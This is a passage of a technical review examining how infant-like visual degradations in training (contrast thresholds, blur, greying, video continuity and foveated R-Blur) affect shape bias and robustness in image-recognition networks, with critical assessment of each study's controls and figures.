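The pictures are another weak point. In a study with 88 participants, Kim and colleagues found that people agreed poorly about the textures, scoring 0.29 compared with 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The results also depend on which answers the test allows. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 4 percent of the pictures when they could choose from all their categories, and in 20 percent when they had to choose from a short list. Kim's team built a replacement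 set with clearer pictures, but did not test the diet on it.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

Before the diet, the best-known way to raise shape bias was to train on style-transferred pictures. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet showed more shape bias. But the training and test pictures were made by the same kind of process, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with style-transferred pictures.

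Lu's team therefore added IllusionBench, a test that does not use style transfer to set shape against texture. In its pictures, the parts of a scene together form the outline of an object. The buildings of a medieval village might form a cat, for example, or the clouds a guitar. There are 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene. The diet-trained network identified the hidden shape in 36.21 percent of the pictures, compared with 8.71 percent after ordinary training. This is a strong result for the diet, because nothing in its training resembled the test. Networks trained on style-transferred pictures did poorly despite their high shape bias, which shows that the standard shape-bias score can mean little by itself.

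The team also inspected the last inner layer of several networks. Only those trained on the diet grouped these pictures by hidden shape, while the others grouped them mainly by scene.

The comparison with large commercial systems deserves less weight. Lu's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (widely available from early 2025) and Meta's downloadable Llama 4 Scout (released in April 2025), all of which are several generations old. The prompt told each model to act as an ImageNet classifier and reply with one of 1,000 category names. It did not mention a hidden shape, so a model that named the scene had followed its instructions. The result shows which cue these models used by default, and they might well have found the shapes if asked to look for them.

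Newer models may still have trouble with outlines. In September 2026, ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* described a study of more than 200 AI models that found a weakness in recognising simple silhouettes, such as a cat's, which people recognise reliably.

### Which part of the diet matters

To separate the effects of acuity, contrast and colour, the team trained one network on each combination of them. Contrast alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, about as high as the full diet in the same experiment. Acuity alone produced 0.41, not much above the ordinary network's 0.34. Each condition had only one network, but different starting weights are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.73 and 0.41.

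Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers put too much emphasis on blur. Blur keeps all the broad waves, including weak ones that add little more than an even texture. The contrast threshold keeps only strong waves, including the broad ones that carry an object's overall form.

The experiment does not cleanly separate contrast from acuity. Fine detail is usually low in contrast, so the contrast threshold removes much of it and acts partly as a blur that adjusts to each picture. The threshold also stays in force much longer than strong blur, which covers only a small part of training because acuity improves quickly in early life. Lu's team suggests that the slow maturation of contrast sensitivity may be one reason for the effect.

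Other work suggests that more blur can have a larger effect. Jang and Tong's strong mixture produced a shape bias above 0.60 without a contrast threshold, but their networks and data were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. A fair test would apply blur and contrast loss for the same duration and have each remove the same amount of information from the images. Nobody seems to have run one.

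Colour contributes little to shape bias in these experiments, but introducing it later in training may make networks more robust. MIT's *Study* describes earlier work by Pawan Sinha's group in which networks trained first on grey pictures and then on colour ones recognised objects more robustly than networks trained only on colour. Sinha's explanation is that a visual system depends less on colour if it learns without "access to rich color at the outset".

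The team also ran the shuffled control that Raj and Gandhi's blur study lacked. It trained DVD-B networks on the same diet in random order, with three networks for each schedule. After a simulated age of 20 months, the networks trained in chronological order had a consistently higher shape bias. This is stronger evidence that order helps than any of the object studies with blur alone provided. But the team reported only shape bias for the shuffled networks, not how they coped with noise, rain or attacks, so the robustness gained from the diet may not depend on its order.

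Even if shuffling worked just as well for a network, it would suit an infant less. Lu and colleagues argue that people cannot finish training their vision before using it, as an engineer can with a network. Poor sight does limited harm while parents are looking after a child, but an adult whose vision kept switching between sharp and blurred would struggle.

In related work, researchers at Indiana University put cameras on babies' heads in Bloomington and Chennai and found that the youngest infants in both places saw mostly high-contrast edges and simple patterns. Indiana University's *The massive scale of daily-life input* reports that an AI system learned to identify images better when it received such pictures in developmental order than in random order. That order concerned what was around the babies rather than how sharply they could see. The diet starts from ordinary photographs instead,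 and Lu's team suggests combining the two approaches.

No outside group appears to have repeated the diet experiments. The closest independent test, *Learning to See Through a Baby’s Eyes* (2025), uses schedules for colour and acuity but not for contrast, so it does not test the team's most distinctive claim.

### Sorting the sixteen distortions

Lu's team tested robustness with 16 distortions, each at five severities. This set overlaps with ImageNet-C but differs from it, and the team reported accuracy instead of mCE. The table sorts the distortions by how closely they resemble the diet or the augmentation that both networks received. This sorting is a judgement, because nobody has calculated Mintun and colleagues' distance measure for the diet.

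| Group | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Seen | Gaussian blur |
| Similar | Defocus, motion and zoom blur; pixelation; JPEG compression |
| Dissimilar | Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise; rain, drizzle, snow and icy window; pixel dropout; wave distortion |

JPEG compression belongs in the middle group because it acts like the contrast threshold. It also describes the picture as waves, although in small blocks, and stores them coarsely to save space, so many weak ones are lost. Pixelation removes fine detail, as blur does.

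At high severities, the diet-trained network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on pixelation, JPEG compression, pixel dropout and wave distortion. The noise and weather results matter most because all eight of those distortions are dissimilar to the training transformations. Jang and Tong's strong blur mixture also helped with noise but not with snow, frost or fog. These results suggest that the diet's benefit extends further beyond the training transformations than the benefit of blur alone.

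Ratios can make small gains look large, however. A rise from 5 to 10 percent doubles a network's accuracy but would still leave it useless in practice. The team also did not compare the diet with AugMix or DeepAugment, which greatly reduce errors on corrupted images without imitating infant vision.

The 16 distortions also leave out fog, changed brightness and reduced contrast, three that strong blur training did not help with. Both networks had already seen changes in brightness during training, but a test with reduced contrast would have been especially informative for a method built on contrast sensitivity. The outcome is hard to predict because the diet teaches a network to do without weak waves, but lowering the contrast weakens the strong ones too.

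For noise, a rough calculation suggests why the threshold might help. Random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel spreads its power evenly over all the waves in a picture. If the noise has a standard deviation of s and the picture has N pixels with an average brightness of m, the power added to each wave, as a share of the strongest wave's power, is about

s² / (N × m²).

If no pixel value is negative, the strongest wave is the average brightness. Strong noise with s = 0.2, in a 224-pixel-square picture with m = 0.45, adds to each wave about four millionths of the strongest wave's power. In DVD-B, the newborn's threshold is 100 millionths if it applies to power. At that stage, the network therefore learns only from waves at least 25 times as powerful as the noise would be, and the noise would change those waves little. The threshold falls as the simulated viewer ages, so this protection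 depends on the network continuing to use what it learned early.

This would mean that noise is less different from the diet's training images than it looks. It would also fit the team's tests of each ingredient separately, in which contrast alone improved robustness to most distortions. Acuity or colour alone helped mainly with motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression, and did almost nothing for noise or weather. The calculation does not explain the gains on rain and snow, which cover parts of the picture with streaks and flakes.

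A more mundane explanation is that deleting waves outright leaves visible artefacts, and a network trained on pictures full of artefacts might have become used to them. Lu's team tried a smoother method that weakens waves gradually and treats neighbouring widths together. The artefacts became less visible, but the pattern of robustness stayed the same. The team used this method on only one network, but the result suggests that artefacts are unlikely to be the main cause.

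The team also compared DVD-B with 20 people on increasingly blurred objects and faces, using data that Jang and Tong published in 2021. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while DVD-B's declined at roughly the same rate as people's. Both DVD-B and the people had encountered blur before, so this comparison does not test robustness to new distortions.

### Attacks and adversarial training

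The diet also gave some protection against adversarial perturbations, although the network had not been trained on any. At the largest bound tested, accuracy under a multi-step attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) was 11 percent for the ordinary network and 39 percent for the diet-trained one. Accuracy rose from 17 to 40 percent under one single-step attack and from 13 to 32 percent under another.

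The bounds on the attacks were tiny, though. The largest for PGD was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest change in colour intensity that an ordinary image file can store. A common bound in attack research, 8/255, is about 31 times as large. So the diet makes a network less fragile, but there is no evidence that the network would withstand attacks of the usual size.

Lu's team also tested what it calls black-box attacks, which add random Gaussian, uniform or impulse noise. These are corruptions, because the noise isn't computed to mislead a particular network. At the highest level of impulse noise, the diet-trained network was about three times as accurate as the ordinary one.

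For comparison, the team trained networks adversarially with PGD at bounds of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. As expected, these networks did well against adversarial attacks, and they also did better than networks trained on the diet under JPEG compression. The networks trained on the diet did as well or better on most of the other distortions, and were about twice as accurate under the heaviest impulse noise. They also had a higher shape bias and took 4.62 times less computing time to train.

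Adversarial training is therefore still the better choice when deliberate attacks are the main concern, while the diet seems to work better against noise and bad weather and to need less computation. But adversarial training is an inconsistent baseline for corruptions, since it did badly in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues and well in those by Raj and Gandhi.

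## Training on video with infant-like colour, sharpness and continuity

Lu and colleagues trained their networks on labelled photographs, but infants learn mostly without labels, from objects that move and turn in front of them. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026, Yusen Cai and three colleagues trained networks on unlabelled video. They increased the video's colour and sharpness during training and used a loss that rewarded similar responses to neighbouring frames.

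### Learning from video without labels

SimCLR, one of the two self-supervised methods Cai's team used, takes the contrastive approach to learning without labels. Software makes two randomly altered copies of each picture in a batch. The network converts each copy into a list of numbers, called its representation. For two copies i and j of the same picture, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

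where z is a representation, sim measures how similar two representations are, and k runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss falls as i and j become more alike and as i becomes less like the other pictures. The temperature τ controls how strongly the most similar of those other pictures count, and a low value makes them dominate.

The second method, DINO, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different view of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

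Two video frames taken moments apart usually show the same object from slightly different angles, so they can replace the altered copies. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, applied self-supervised learning to video from children's head cameras to find out how far general learning mechanisms could explain a child's early visual knowledge.

Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, pretrained a network on pairs of frames from the same 2.56-second clip. Fog, motion blur and similar corruptions reduced this network's accuracy less than that of networks pretrained on still images, especially at the highest severities. But the researchers also blurred some training frames and selected their 1.18 million clips to match ImageNet's categories, so the pairing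 may not be the only cause of this robustness.

The order of the footage may also matter. Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues got the best results when training began with video from the youngest infants, and attributed this to the simple, slowly changing scenes those infants saw.

### The three parts of CATDiet

Cai's team calls its method CATDiet, where CAT stands for colour, acuity and temporality. The colour part mixes each frame with a grey copy of itself, as Lu and colleagues did, and the acuity part applies Gaussian blur. Each part has five stages and lasts 30 epochs.

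| Stage | Share of full colour | Epochs | Blur (σ, in pixels) | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–36% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 36–52% | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 52–68% | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 68–84% | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 84–100% | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The pictures are 224 pixels wide. By the formula Lu's team used, a blur of σ = 4 at that width corresponds to about 20/270 vision, much sharper than a newborn's 20/600. CATDiet has no equivalent of the contrast threshold, the part that had the largest effect in Lu's experiments.

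The temporality part treats neighbouring frames as a matching pair. The main experiments used frames from CO3D, a collection of videos in which a camera circles an object. The team took ten frames from each circle, so neighbouring frames are about 36 degrees apart, a bigger change in viewpoint than an infant would normally see from one moment to the next.

Halving or doubling the spacing between frames hardly changed the results. Replacing the real neighbouring frames with artificially warped copies of a single frame lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.0 to 70.6 percent. The benefit therefore seems to come from real views of an object from several sides, and smooth motion may not be essential.

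### Results on object videos

Cai and colleagues trained on ten categories of CO3D, with about 4,500 objects in all. They then froze the network and trained a linear readout, a single layer of weighted sums that predicts the category from the frozen representation. The readout learned from labelled clean frames. For the test, the team applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to frames of objects that were not in the training set. The corruption error is the divided mCE. These are the results for SimCLR with a ResNet, in percent:

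| Training | Corruption error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour part only | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| Acuity part only | 86.7 | 55.8 |
| Temporality part only | 86.2 | 60.9 |
| All three (CATDiet) | 72.3 | 72.4 |

The combination did much better than any single part. Some of the improvement reflects better recognition in general, since clean accuracy also rose.

The team also varied the order of the colour stages. The corruption error was 84.4 in the natural order, 87.3 in the shuffled control, 90.8 with full colour throughout and 95.2 in reverse. So 3.5 of the 6.4 points gained over full colour did not depend on the order. As with Raj and Gandhi's reversed schedule, the reverse order may have done poorly simply because of its final stage, which here used nearly grey frames.

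The remaining 2.9 points are evidence that order matters, but differences in temperature may also have contributed. Cai and colleagues lowered SimCLR's temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 as the colour and acuity stages advanced, and did not report the temperatures used for the shuffled and reversed networks. Temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because networks trained with each part also beat their comparison networks under DINO, whose temperatures stayed fixed.

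Cai's team also sees parallels with brain development. The network's Fisher information, which Achille and colleagues used to measure sensitivity to the weights, peaked around the fifth epoch and then declined. In the shuffled network, it only declined. The density of connections in macaque V1 also rises and then falls over the animal's life. The CATDiet network's accuracy at judging which of two things in a rendered scene was nearer also rose sharply around the fifth epoch.

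But the first stage lasts ten epochs, so both changes came before the pictures began to sharpen or gain colour. The progression to better pictures therefore cannot have caused them, though starting with heavily degraded ones may have. In another test, the network judged depth correctly in three rendered scenes modelled on the "visual cliff", a glass-covered drop that infants hesitate to cross. Each scene had two possible answers, so guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

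### Why greying might help

Neighbouring video frames usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little about form. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, found evidence that this happens. They trained vision transformers on video from adults' head cameras and rewarded similar representations for frames within about 300 milliseconds of each other. They then showed the networks 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours.

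Networks trained without augmentation grouped these objects by colour. Blurring, cropping or mirroring the training frames did not change this, but turning some frames grey or randomly changing their colours led the networks to group the objects by shape. This suggests that training in full colour throughout was a weak baseline for Cai's colour schedule, because ordinary random colour changes might have given much of the same benefit.

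Pandey and colleagues then replaced the augmentation with a simple artificial retina that kept colour in a central region and turned the rest of each frame grey. With a small colour region, all but the smallest networks grouped objects by shape, but with a larger one they grouped them by colour. When the retina was more realistic, with coarser vision towards the edges and a centre that moved to prominent parts of the scene, the networks grouped objects by shape even with a larger centre.

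The same researchers tested continuity by simulating what a newborn chick would see in a bare chamber with one rotating object. Earlier work on real and simulated chicks, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, had shown that networks trained on such views could recognise a familiar object from new angles. Pandey's team found that all except the smallest transformers also learned to group new objects by shape, but only if the frames stayed in their original order. Their shuffling separated neighbouring frames, whereas Cai's shuffled control mixed the stages of colour and blur.

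Convolutional networks also failed with shuffled frames, though they needed less variety of viewpoint than transformers. The study by Pandey and colleagues helps explain why greying could be useful, but it does not show that greying makes a network robust, because they did not test any network on corrupted pictures.

### CombDiet and video from an infant's head camera

CATDiet leaves out most of the augmentation that SimCLR and DINO normally use. Cai and colleagues therefore built a longer version, CombDiet, which uses CATDiet for the first 30 percent of training and standard augmentation for the rest. CombDiet pairs neighbouring frames throughout.

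The team chose 30 percent because it gave better clean accuracy than 50 or 70 percent. In that test, SimCLR with a vision transformer (ViT) reached 74.4 percent on the ten CO3D categories, compared with 75.3 percent for the same kind of network with standard training and no CATDiet stage.

For a more natural setting, Cai's team used head-camera recordings from a child known as S in the SAYCam collection. S wore the camera for about two hours a week from the age of 6 months to 30 months, and *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) puts the total at 194 hours. The team took a two-second clip every two minutes, at five frames a second, which gave about 35,000 training frames, or just under two hours of video. None of the footage comes from the first six months of life, when infants' sight is poorest.

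The table gives the divided mCE on corrupted frames from the child's camera and on corrupted ImageNet pictures. For the shuffled control, the team mixed up the CATDiet stages and then continued training with standard augmentation.

| Network | Test | CombDiet | Shuffled | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | Infant video | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.7 |
| SimCLR, ViT | ImageNet | 71.4 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
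| SimCLR, ResNet | Infant video | 77.3 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | ImageNet | 63.9 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| DINO, ViT | Infant video | 75.7 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| DINO, ViT | ImageNet | 69.8 | 77.3 | 69.8 |
| DINO, ResNet | Infant video | 80.7 | 101.1 | 92.0 |
| DINO, ResNet | ImageNet | 66.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |

CombDiet had the lowest error in seven of the eight comparisons and tied with standard training in the other. In the tied case, its accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 65.6 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for standard training. The ImageNet test had only 15 categories, and the readout had been trained on clean ImageNet pictures, although the frozen network had not.

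The comparison with standard training does not show which part of CombDiet helped, because the standard networks lacked both the CATDiet stage and the pairing of neighbouring frames. No control network combined standard augmentation with paired frames from start to finish. The description of the shuffled control does not mention paired frames in the second phase, so it is unclear whether that control used them. If it did not, order alone does not explain the gap between it and CombDiet.

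Some shuffled DINO networks probably failed to train properly. When Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 50 CO3D categories, the shuffled DINO network with a ViT classified only 16.8 percent of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 80 percent for both CombDiet and standard training. Changing the order during the first 30 epochs should not lower accuracy so much after 70 more epochs of standard training. The SimCLR results give a more believable estimate of the effect of order. On the same 50 categories, a ResNet trained with SimCLR had a corruption error of 70.3 with CombDiet, 79.8 in the shuffled control and 84.0 with standard training.

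With more data, CombDiet was not always better than standard training. With 50 categories, a ResNet trained with DINO had almost the same corruption error under CombDiet as under standard training (76.2 and 76.6), but its clean accuracy was 5 points lower under CombDiet.

### What the tests can establish

Of the 15 test corruptions, the four blurs and pixelation resemble the training blur, and defocus blur resembles it most. None of the 15 simply removes colour. Cai's team published only the average error over all 15, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the blurs. The colour part of the training also lowered the average error but involved no blur, so resemblance to the training blur cannot explain every gain.

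Standard augmentation for contrastive methods such as SimCLR usually includes some Gaussian blur and conversion to greyscale. If Cai's team kept the usual settings, the standard networks were also trained on blurred and grey images, so CombDiet's advantage over them does not come simply from training on blur.

Because the readouts were trained only on clean pictures, any extra tolerance of corruption must come from the frozen network. But a linear readout measures how easily a category can be extracted from the representation, and 10 or 15 categories are much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000. The results support a benefit for networks trained on small sets of video, but they do not show that it would persist after training on millions of clips or fine-tuning the whole network. Cai and colleagues say that CombDiet suits clips of a single large, central object, and that its value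 for cluttered head-camera video is still an open question.

### Is the shape bias human-like?

Of the four CombDiet networks, SimCLR with a ResNet had the highest shape bias, at 41.7 percent, and the other three scored between 20.7 and 25.9 percent. Cai and colleagues describe this shape bias as human-like, but humans scored about 96 percent in an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

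However, the two measures differ. Cai's team divided each network's number of shape answers by the number of pictures for which any of three networks (CombDiet, shuffled or standard) had matched either the shape or the texture. A network's score therefore falls when it matches neither cue in a picture for which another network matched one. The usual formula might give CombDiet a higher score, but the published figures do not support the comparison with people.

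The test was also tiny, because only three of its 16 categories (cars, cats and chairs) overlap with those from the infant video. The full set has an average of five pictures for each pairing of a shape with a texture, so three categories would leave about 30 pictures in which shape and texture conflict. The published percentages fit a test of that size. For SimCLR with a ResNet, CombDiet scored 41.7 percent and standard training 37.5 percent, which equal 10 and 9 pictures out of 24.

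The silhouette test shows objects as solid black shapes and has 30 pictures, ten in each of three categories. CombDiet beat standard training with both transformers and tied with it for DINO with a ResNet. For SimCLR with a ResNet, CombDiet scored 46.7 percent and standard training 56.7 percent, a difference of three pictures. Three of the comparison networks scored 33.3 percent, which a network would get by assigning every silhouette to one category, such as chair.

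Losing texture affects children much less. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes experiments in which children recognised familiar objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic pictures, and better than from blurred ones.

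## Blurring and greying the image away from the point of gaze

Lu's and Cai's teams degrade the whole picture early in training and restore it later, to mimic an infant's improving sight. Adult vision is foveated, meaning that it is sharp only near the point of gaze, so the image stays poor across more than 99 percent of the visual field. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023) suggest that constant exposure to such poor images helps make human vision robust by making it rely less on fine detail. To test this, they trained networks on pictures that grow blurrier and greyer with distance from a chosen point.

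### Three ways to simulate foveation

Engineers first simulated foveation to save computing power. *Foveation* (Pramod and Deza, 2026) traces the work back to log-polar mapping, which robotics researchers used in the early 1990s. This mapping warps a picture so that the area around the point of gaze takes up more pixels and the surroundings fewer. V1 similarly devotes a disproportionately large area to the centre of the view.

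Adaptive Gaussian blurring, which Geisler and Perry introduced in 1998, blurs an image more strongly with distance from the point of gaze but does not change the image's layout.

Texture models followed in the early 2010s. They divide the view into patches that grow larger with distance from the point of gaze, and fill each patch with new texture that has the same statistics as the original. Edges and stripes survive, but not in their exact places. The result imitates crowding, the difficulty of telling apart objects that are close together in the corner of the eye. The early models took six hours to a day to produce one picture, while later versions based on neural networks take seconds.

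Blur averages away fine detail, warping skips pixels far from the point of gaze, and texture models keep fine detail but lose its arrangement. Because these methods remove different information, they may protect a network against different distortions.

### How R-Blur alters a picture

Shah and colleagues call their method R-Blur, short for Retina Blur. It starts by adding Gaussian noise, to imitate the irregular firing of the eye's light-sensitive cells. It then measures how far each pixel (x, y) lies from the fixation point (x_f, y_f), the place where the simulated viewer is looking:

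e = max( |x − x_f|, |y − y_f| ) / W,

where W is the width of the picture. Using the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances produces square zones instead of round ones, which a computer can blur faster.

Two curves convert this distance into acuity. One stands for cones, the cells that provide sharp colour vision, and the other for rods, which detect light but not colour:

colour acuity A_C = D(e; 0.12)

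grey acuity A_G = 0.12 × (1 − D(e; 0.09))

D(e; s) = max[ Laplace(e; s), Cauchy(e; 2.5s) ]

The Laplace curve has a sharp peak at e = 0 and the Cauchy curve has a long tail. Taking the larger of the two makes colour acuity fall steeply near the fixation point and slowly farther out. Grey acuity is lowest at the fixation point and never rises above 0.12.

R-Blur then makes a colour copy and a grey copy of the picture and blurs each according to its own acuity A, with a standard deviation in pixels of

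σ = 0.05 × W × (1 − A).

Finally, it mixes the two copies. If v_C and v_G are the values of a pixel in the blurred copies, the result is

v = (A_C × v_C + A_G × v_G) / (A_C + A_G).

As printed, the curves rise above 1 near the fixation point, which would make the blur negative. Rescaling them to peak at 1 gives a maximum blur of about 11 pixels on a 224-pixel picture, close to the 10.9 the paper reports. With this rescaling, the colour copy has a blur of about 6 pixels at 22 pixels from the fixation point, and colour makes up 84 percent of the mixture there. At 112 pixels from the fixation point, the blur is about 10 pixels and colour makes up 37 percent of the mixture.

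During training, R-Blur uses a new random fixation point for every 32 images and varies the size of the sharp zone, so the same object appears sharp in one epoch and blurred in another. At test time, the sharp zone is about 48 pixels wide, and DeepGaze III, a network that predicts where people look, selects five fixation points in turn. The recognition network averages its outputs over the five views.

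Ordinary augmentation stops when training ends, but R-Blur also runs at test time, so the network never receives an intact picture. Any added robustness could therefore come from the filter as well as from what the network learned. Training takes only about 10 percent longer than for a plain network, but classifying a picture takes about three times as long with five preset fixations and about 13 times as long with five predicted ones.

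### Results on ImageNet

Shah and colleagues compared R-Blur with other methods on a double-width 18-layer ResNet. Because adversarial attacks take a lot of computing, they used only 2,000 ImageNet test pictures, two from each category. They applied 17 corruptions at five severities to each picture, producing 170,000 corrupted images. The attacks were white-box (the attacker knows the network's weights) and used 25 steps of an improved version of PGD. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

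| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3 | 33.6 | 0.1 |
| Average over five shifted, rotated and slanted views | 68.3 | 30.8 | 2.0 |
| Warped sampling | 67.7 | 32.5 | 2.2 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 39.0 | 17.2 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

R-Blur had the highest accuracy on corrupted pictures, ahead of even a network with a simulated V1 in front of it, which scored 35.8 percent. Compared with the plain network, R-Blur was 5.4 points more accurate on corrupted pictures but 9.8 points less accurate on clean ones. It helped only when the corruption was heavy. At the mildest severity, R-Blur scored 52 percent and the plain network 53, while at the greatest severity R-Blur scored 23 percent and the plain network 13.

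Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted pictures by only 0.6 points, which is closer to the poor result of Hendrycks and colleagues than to the good one of Raj and Gandhi. But it was far better than R-Blur against attacks.

R-Blur's 17.2 percent accuracy also combines results from attacks of different strengths. R-Blur classified 35 percent of the pictures correctly with an L-infinity bound of 0.002, 18 percent at 0.004 and 2 percent at 0.008. The last bound is about 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, so R-Blur offers almost no protection on ImageNet against attacks of ordinary strength. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, lowered R-Blur's accuracy by at most another 3 points.

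Shah and colleagues suggest that better fixation points could recover the accuracy lost on clean images. They tried 49 points on each image and counted it as correct if the network classified it correctly from any of them. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 10 points, roughly matching the plain network. This estimate is optimistic because choosing the right view required knowing the correct answer, and the plain network was not tested with 49 views per image.

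### How new were the corruptions?

Shah and colleagues left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of the corruption test because R-Blur itself uses them, but they kept other types of noise (shot, impulse and speckle) and blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom). Pixelation and JPEG compression also remove fine detail, and changed saturation resembles greying. The other seven of the 17 corruptions are clearly dissimilar to the training transformations: snow, frost, fog, spatter, changed brightness, changed contrast and elastic warping.

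The benefit of R-Blur probably extends beyond noise and blur to weather or digital effects, because it had the highest median accuracy at the greatest severity in most of the four categories of corruption. The three noises and four blurs could still account for the whole improvement if accuracy on them rose by an average of 13 points. This is possible because R-Blur was much better on noise than any other method compared.

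Shah and colleagues argue that training on Gaussian noise cannot explain the gains on other noises, because Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one noise does not usually help with another. This argument is weak because the striking failure that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 was between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Shot and speckle noise are much more like Gaussian noise, and differ mainly in being stronger where the picture is brighter. Blurring at test time also averages out many kinds of noise before the network receives the picture.

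A network trained with the same added noise but no foveation would show how much the noise contributes. Shah and colleagues trained such a network and tested it against attacks, but left it out of the corruption test.

### Certified accuracy under stronger noise

The noise-only network does appear in a test of certified accuracy, which measures how often a network's answer is correct and provably unchanged by any perturbation up to a given size. Surviving an attack shows only that the network can resist that particular attack.

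The method, called randomised smoothing, classifies 100,000 copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up in a share p of the copies, no perturbation with an L2 size below

r = σ_c × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Because p is a cautious estimate from a sample, the guarantee holds with at least 99.9 percent confidence. With σ_c = 0.25 and p = 97.7 percent, for example, r is 0.5. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly with an r at least that large.

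Larger radii need stronger noise, because r cannot exceed about four times σ_c with this many copies. Shah and colleagues used this to test whether the networks generalise to stronger noise than they were trained on. They trained both R-Blur and the noise-only network with noise of 0.125, then certified them on 200 pictures from each dataset. The noise-only network did slightly better when the certification noise was also 0.125, but at 0.25 R-Blur led by more than 10 percentage points on ImageNet at radii near 1.

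Shah and colleagues conclude that R-Blur generalises beyond its training conditions, while the noise-only network overfits to them. Ten points correspond to only 20 pictures. The larger problem is that the test changed the strength of the noise but not its type, so it shows only that R-Blur tolerates a stronger version of a distortion it was trained on.

The filter may explain much of this tolerance. A Gaussian blur of 10 pixels reduces independent pixel noise about 35-fold, by the averaging rule given earlier, so very little of the noise outside the sharp zone reaches the network at either strength. This would also fit the team's finding that an R-Blur network trained without any noise still achieved more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with noise.

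### How much of the effect is foveation?

To measure what each part of R-Blur contributes, the team removed parts one at a time and replaced them with uniform versions. This experiment used Ecoset-10, a subset of ecoset with ten categories and 1,000 test pictures, and attacks with an L-infinity bound of 0.008.

| Version | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 44 |
| Preset instead of predicted fixations | 45 |
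| No greying | 43 |
| One central fixation | 34 |
| No blur | 17 |
| No noise | 11 |
| Uniform blur and noise | 36 |
| Noise alone | 30 |
| Uniform blur alone | 5 |
| Uniform greying alone | 0 |

Noise matters most, since removing it lowers the score by 33 points, and noise alone scores 30 percent, compared with 44 percent for the full method. Adaptive blur is the next most important, while greying and predicted gaze make no clear difference. The contributions do not simply add up, because the version without blur included noise but did worse than noise alone.

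Foveation improves on uniform blur and noise by 8 points, but this advantage seems to depend on having several views. With a single central fixation, R-Blur scored 34 percent, about the same as uniform blur and noise. More fixations can help a foveated network because each shows a different part of the picture sharply, but they could not have helped the network with uniform blur, whose input is the same at every fixation point. Averaging over several views is not enough by itself, as the five shifted and rotated views gave little protection on ImageNet.

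Noise also provides most of R-Blur's protection on ImageNet when the attack is weak. At a bound of 0.002, the noise-only network scored 34 percent and R-Blur scored 35. At 0.004, the noise-only network scored 10 percent and R-Blur scored 18, so foveation does seem to help against stronger attacks. All these comparisons concern attacks, so R-Blur's better accuracy on corrupted pictures could have a different mix of causes.

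Other work also suggests that several views can help without any peripheral blur. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) tested a network that first processes a shrunken version of the whole picture and then small crops from several places. Under PGD attacks, it classified 57.8 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 31.5 percent for a standard ResNet-50. But the attacks were computed on a different network, without knowledge of the one being tested, which makes them much easier to withstand than white-box attacks. The network also worked at a low resolution, which may have removed part of the perturbation.

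### Warping the picture instead of blurring it

The warped sampling in the ImageNet comparison comes from *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020). The method samples pixels densely around a fixation point and more sparsely farther away, then arranges them in an image of the original size. The centre looks magnified and the edges squeezed. Fixation points are random during training, and at test time the network averages its outputs over five preset points.

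Unlike R-Blur, warping did not reduce clean accuracy in the team's own experiments, and on ImageNet it raised accuracy from 59.5 to 62.9 percent. Part of that gain comes from averaging over five views, since averaging over five ordinary crops reached 61.3 percent.

Warping also improved accuracy under small attacks, in some tests by tens of percentage points, but made no significant difference under large ones. To find out why warping helped, Reddy and colleagues removed pixels evenly across the picture and then enlarged it again. This made the network less robust than the best ordinary one. They conclude that the improvement comes from the uneven sampling, perhaps because it leads the network to learn larger features.

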